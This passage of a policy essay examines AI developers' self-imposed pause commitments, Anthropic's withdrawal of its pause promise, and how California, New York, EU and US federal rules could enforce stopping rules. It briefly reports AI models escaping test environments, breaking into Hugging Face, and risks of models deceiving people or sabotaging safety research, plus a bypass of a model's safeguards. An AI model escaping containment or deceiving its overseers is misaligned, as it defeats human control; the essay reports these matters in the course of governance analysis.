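Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is roughly the situation Anthropic fears. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky acknowledges that this part of the policy signals intentions but doesn't solve the coordination problem.

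Later versions have left the conditions for delay largely unchanged. Anthropic lists no substantive change to them in its summaries of versions 3.1 to 3.3, although version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 kept the same approach.

### Had any model met the old condition?

Anthropic never announced that a model had reached a threshold for which it lacked the safeguards. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do an entry-level researcher's whole job. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Deciding that the model could do the job probably wouldn't have caused a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security and would mainly have needed to explain how it had addressed the risk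 of misaligned behaviour. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

The next thresholds up, for helping state weapons programmes and for dramatically speeding up AI research, were the ones that could have forced Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky reports that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. Anthropic's announcement describes restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The company therefore withdrew the promise when it could see that a model might meet the condition for a pause, but before any model had.

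Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* linked the change to a pressure campaign by the Pentagon that month. The change can't have originated with the campaign, because Karnofsky had been pushing for it since February 2025. He didn't want to wait until the last moment, which he thought might come fairly soon, because abandoning the promise then would have looked much more like joining a race to the bottom.

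### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

The danger to the world depends on every developer. Anthropic reasons that if one stops to build safeguards and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

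Some safeguards also looked impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which says RAND's highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The old policy was slightly less demanding than this example suggests, since Williams and Freund equate the next standard Anthropic would have had to meet with RAND's second-highest level. Even so, Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic could protect its weights from state-backed attackers within two years unless it paused, possibly for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect was similar.

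Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to produce evidence that would persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished.

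Karnofsky expects that a company that paused alone without better evidence would look deluded, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leader in a race can most credibly propose a draw, so a company that wants everyone to slow down should try to stay in front. He thinks a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, which he describes in a private document, but he doesn't trust anyone to define them well enough in advance to make a promise about them.

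Karnofsky disclosed in *We're not ready* that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her. The theory that Anthropic serves the world best by staying ahead is also very good for its shareholders. This doesn't make his argument wrong, and he is unusually frank about its weak points.

### The critics' answer

Mowshowitz is glad that Anthropic announced the change openly instead of quietly editing the policy before a release, but he still counts it as a broken promise. He thinks only the threat of public anger enforced the policy, so Anthropic can't reasonably treat that anger as another reason to avoid commitments. From now on, he writes, "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. Its six-week training delay might qualify,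 as might the pause on new releases that Eadicicco (2026) describes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out later. He also quotes Hubinger, who in 2023 scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger replies that he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Habryka answers that the policy left out the most important condition, which was whether Anthropic's leaders would still think pausing was a good idea when the time came.

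Habryka has the stronger argument. An employee who tells a worried outsider that the conditions are "very clear" is inviting that person to rely on them, even though the policy always allowed amendments. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, concedes much of this. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that many staff, himself included, had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as more ironclad than made sense.

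Chris Painter of METR liked the new reports and roadmap but told Time he worried that, without a definite trigger, the danger might build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

The protest grew much larger in November. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers, who also cited the withdrawn promise, published the statement the day before Anthropic's stock market launch. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the organisers' own newsletter, that it had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that one signer was a prominent accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible and so presumably doesn't want Anthropic to pause. The signatures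 therefore show how widely people distrust the company's reputation for safety, but not how many signers want the old promise restored.

### Was the promise unwise, or just not credible?

The competition argument is evidence that Anthropic's promise to pause was unwise, but it is much better evidence that the promise wasn't credible. The promise was unwise if pausing alone would make the world less safe. If Anthropic was never going to accept falling behind, the promise wasn't credible, whether or not keeping it would have done any good.

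Whether a company does harm by pausing alone depends heavily on how long it stops. It would certainly lose its lead, and most of its influence, if it stopped for years, but it might not if it stopped for six weeks, as Anthropic chose to do in November. The forecasts for that delay suggest that a short pause by one company achieves little, not that it backfires. The old policy was flawed because it set no limit on how long a pause could last, but Anthropic could have fixed this by promising to stop for up to, say, three months and then publicly reconsidering.

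The case that the promise wasn't credible is simpler. Everyone involved knew about competition in 2023, when METR's proposal already included a waiver for it. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation weren't new in 2026 either. According to Verbeek, a decision-maker needs new information to reasonably reopen a decision. The ambiguity of the tests was new, unlike the existence of rivals. Karnofsky also doesn't believe any frontier company will unilaterally pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like this. OpenAI's partial halt on Astra was perhaps a small exception.

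Williams and Freund reach a similar view but are more sympathetic to Anthropic. They disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They now consider the reports and roadmap a real gain in openness, although Anthropic is still "grading its own homework". They would have liked firmer promises that placed little burden on Anthropic, such as a minimum number of staff working on the roadmap's goals. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Several had loosened their own pause commitments by July, though nobody has shown that Anthropic's example was the reason.

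The promise had some effect, and the critics go too far if they mean otherwise. It led Anthropic to build safeguards that it might otherwise have neglected, and withdrawing it took Karnofsky a year of work and lost the company a good deal of trust. But the promise never stopped any training or release, and Anthropic removed it before a model could test it.

Anthropic could withdraw the promise because it can change the policy without any outsider's consent and publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Six months' notice of any change, in the spirit of Schelling's advice, would have let Anthropic correct its mistakes while keeping the old rule in force for any model about to reach the threshold.

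### Slowing everyone at once

If competition makes pausing impossible, the obvious remedy is to slow competitors too. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), So8res argues that anyone who builds dangerous AI because they can't stop the race has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances. Williams and Freund had made a milder version of this point in the spring. They thought Anthropic's lobbying for regulation fell short of what its own reasoning called for.

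The 1,171 employees who signed July's open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

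ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated the employees' request, which was for the means to slow down rather than a slowdown itself. Kaplan signed the request five months after defending the end of Anthropic's promise to pause. His positions were consistent because he had objected only to stopping alone.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei's second essay, in November, proposed five principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing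 and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) doesn't think Amodei should set the pace, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow. Karnofsky sees the leader as the most credible party to propose a slowdown, but to everyone else an agreed slowdown can look like an attempt to protect the leader's position. A law that applied to everyone could still be a good idea if Anthropic didn't write it.

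### What would somebody have to check?

A company that slows down only if its rivals do has to know what they are doing. Anthropic admits in its appendix on competitors that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Rivals' internal models and those still in training are especially hard to assess from outside.

Large training runs are probably the easiest thing to monitor, because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. But a company can use the same chips to pretrain a new model, run RL on an old one or serve customers, so an inspector would need records of what the chips were doing. A limit on using AI to improve AI would be even harder to enforce, because the work is staff and models writing code and running experiments inside the company. Only someone with access to internal systems could check compliance, which is the best argument for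 embedded evaluators.

Those evaluators also need to be independent. Version 3.0 bars reviewers with a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. Karnofsky expects this to rule out a lot of candidates, because many employees share social circles with safety researchers and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. And an evaluator who finds a breach needs somebody to report it to. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring with banking supervision, because bank regulators have an effect only when the government backs them with serious penalties.

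A law with penalties could remove much of the competitive pressure, and governments could help with security that no company can manage alone, but neither would make an ambiguous test result clearer. A legal limit also needs an agreed measure of what it limits, and Anthropic had to clarify its own measure of progress within six weeks of publishing version 3.0. Readers had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress might mean doubling what researchers get done or doubling how fast the models improve. Anthropic meant how fast the models improve, which is probably the harder threshold to reach because it also depends on the supply of chips.

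## Can law hold AI developers to the stopping rules they wrote?

California law can hold developers to their stopping rules to a limited extent. Since January 2026, it has required the largest AI developers to follow their own scaling policies, but they can rewrite those policies whenever they like, and the penalty for breaking one is at most $1 million per violation. The European Union can impose far larger penalties and take a model off the market, but its powers may not cover training. The US government imposed the most abrupt halt of 2026 for reasons unrelated to the developer's own policy.

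### What California made compulsory

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53; State of California, 2025) applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

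Because the law requires a company to "comply with" its framework, the company can no longer excuse itself for breaking it. The state's Attorney General can sue even if everyone at the company agrees with the decision.

The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards and reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It doesn't have to include a condition for stopping. A company that promises to pause at a threshold breaks the law if it carries on, whereas a company that promises only to consider the matter carefully has very little to break. The law therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to take pause triggers out. (This probably isn't why Anthropic removed its own in February, since Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change months before California passed the law.)

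SB 53 lets a company amend its framework easily. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but it needs nobody's permission, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Anthropic dropped its duty to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and it only had to publish the new text and its reasons.

Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. OpenAI took in that much revenue about every 20 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. Several violations would cost more, but the law has no rule for counting them, so a forbidden training run that lasts ten weeks might count as one violation or as seventy, one for each day.

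The Attorney General also has to find out about a violation. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on the most serious risks if they report that their company has broken the law. Companies must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The duty to report incidents is narrower. For example, nobody died or was injured when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report the break-in unless the models had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

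### The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first dispute arose within weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. It was a coding model and the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards to keep such a model from going rogue, for instance by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. If so, OpenAI should have delayed the release until it had done so.

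OpenAI replied that the condition hadn't been met. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a High rating for cybersecurity came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its meaning in the model's safety report.

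The Midas Project thought OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since its previous, weaker model already had the highest scores in the world on tests of completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has some merit. A model that can hack but can't work for long without human help is less likely to go rogue than one that can do both. But the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. It also published its interpretation alongside the model that benefited from it. Larkfield's committee did much the same when it decided that its volunteers weren't really beginners.

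A court could settle what the framework meant, but only if the Attorney General sued. His office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It doesn't appear to have announced any action since, so nobody in authority has accepted or rejected OpenAI's reading. If the case ever reaches court, it could matter that SB 53 excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to comply.

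Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A company may choose and change its own plan, but it must follow the plan and not lie about it.

### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In between, lawmakers cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

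*An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the final text, repeats California's duty to comply with the framework and its 30-day rule for amendments almost word for word. New York requires critical incidents to be reported within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

New York's Act bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement is mostly a list of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials can't refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement doesn't work as a safety licence. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The new office in charge can write further rules on what companies must report and publish, so it may learn much more about them than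 California does, but it can't order them to stop developing or deploying a model.

### "Acceptable" risk in the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, roughly those that could cause harm on a very large scale. A company can show how it does so by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), though signing doesn't prove that it obeys the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta hasn't.

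The code contains a stopping rule. Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or a signatory can foresee that they soon will be, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before continuing. It must also restrict, withhold or recall the model if necessary. The rule covers training as well as release, and it still applies to Anthropic, whose own policy now lets it proceed with a dangerous model if it publishes its reasons.

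However, each company decides what "acceptable" means. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must also leave a margin for tests that miss something and safeguards that fail. The company makes the first judgement, and before release it sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable and what could make that explanation no longer valid. Neither American state requires this much detail.

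Signatories can amend their frameworks without permission too. They must record how and why they made each change, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. The framework must also stay at least "state-of-the-art", which gives the Commission some grounds to object if a company weakens it. At least once a year, and sooner after some serious incidents, a company must check whether it has followed its framework and note any lapses.

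### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model for testing, and require a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission describes talks with companies as its first choice and the formal powers as a fallback.

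The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the maximum for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. He also warns that the unit supervising the most powerful models is small and that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate those models.

The first cases came from the summer's break-ins. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report described by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. One subject of the requests was whether the companies run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. By 4 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could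 open that month or be delayed until January, according to unnamed Bloomberg sources cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research, and the models escaped during tests, so some lawyers think the incidents are outside the Commission's authority. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The code supports this view, because its signatories recognise that they should manage risks during development, before a model goes on the market, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act's scope.

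If the lawyers are right, the Commission can enforce a company's promise not to release a model, but not a promise to stop training it. A duty to pause training applies while the model is still in the laboratory, when the exemption is most likely to protect the developer.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government has already stopped a frontier model without relying on any of this. Anthropic had just launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a limited group of partners when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees who are foreign nationals.

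Fortune (2026) reported that the department used national security export controls. Under these controls, giving a foreigner access to a technology inside the United States can count as exporting it. Digital Applied's *Fable 5 & Mythos Hit US Export Controls* (2026), a guide from a marketing company, identifies the order as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. Such a letter tells a particular company that it now needs a licence. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

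Anthropic said the government hadn't specified its security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it called the order a misunderstanding. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. Gizmodo's *Class of AI Models Hyped as Scarily Powerful Apparently Scared the Government* described this as an odd claim from a company that had spent April warning that such models could reshape cybersecurity. Anthropic could have been right about the demonstration and the government right to worry about the model, but that's hard to judge without the government's evidence.

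The order was a poor fit for that danger because it did not restrict American customers, and an American who knew about the bypass could misuse Fable 5 as easily as a foreigner could. Americans lost access only because Anthropic turned the models off for everyone.

In late June the government let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the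 company had changed.

This halt certainly bound Anthropic, which had paying customers for Fable 5 and plainly wanted to keep them. But the company hadn't written the rule and couldn't have anticipated the halt from any published threshold. Like Philadelphia Electric, it had to work out the conditions for restarting with the agency that had shut it down. The order also restricted access to the models, not training, although barring foreign employees from using them must have disrupted some research.

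Axios reported that in the last full week of June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, after a request from the US government. OpenAI could presumably have refused, but officials had just forced a competitor's best models off the market. The government doesn't need a legal basis to make a request, and it has no licence requirement to lift when the request ends, so it is much harder for outsiders to establish what worried the officials or what satisfied them.

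### Three bills in Congress

Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, though no federal law required developers to get models approved. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would explicitly create such powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. They would also leave stronger state laws in force.

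Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to reactor licensing because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block models but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would get its model blocked.

Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see whether a training run had stopped. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

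### Would any of this stop Larkfield?

| Law | Must a company follow its own policy? | Outside judge | Limit on amendments | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | A court, if California's Attorney General sues | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | A court, if New York's Attorney General sues | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
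| EU AI Act and code | Signatories commit to it | The Commission | Record the reasons, send the AI Office a copy, and stay state-of-the-art | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Stopping would have cost Larkfield $300 million. Openly defying its policy would have cost an estimated $350 million, amending it $80 million and quietly reinterpreting it $20 million. If a court counted a single violation, SB 53 would add at most $1 million to the cost of defiance or of a reinterpretation that the court rejected, and almost nothing to the cost of an amendment. Larkfield would still carry on, because reinterpreting the policy would cost far less than stopping.

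The EU's fines are large enough to change the result. Suppose that Larkfield has signed the code and has a turnover of $20 billion, so that the maximum fine is $600 million. Let p be the chance that the Commission sees through a dishonest reinterpretation and imposes the full fine. Reinterpreting then costs more than stopping if

20 + 600p > 300

which means that p must be above about 47%. If Larkfield expected a fine of half the maximum, p would have to be above 93%. The Commission has only begun to use its powers, so Larkfield could reasonably expect better odds than that. Its model is also still in training, and its lawyers would point to the research exemption.

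Amending a stopping rule is still the easier way to avoid it under all three laws, because none of them requires a company to wait for anyone's consent. But in the EU, according to Christoph, when a company under scrutiny offers a commitment to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases. A developer could offer a pause trigger this way, with a threshold and an exit condition, and presumably couldn't rewrite it afterwards without the Commission's agreement. This would be the closest an AI developer has come to limits like those in a reactor's licence. If the Commission opens its investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, it could ask for such a commitment.
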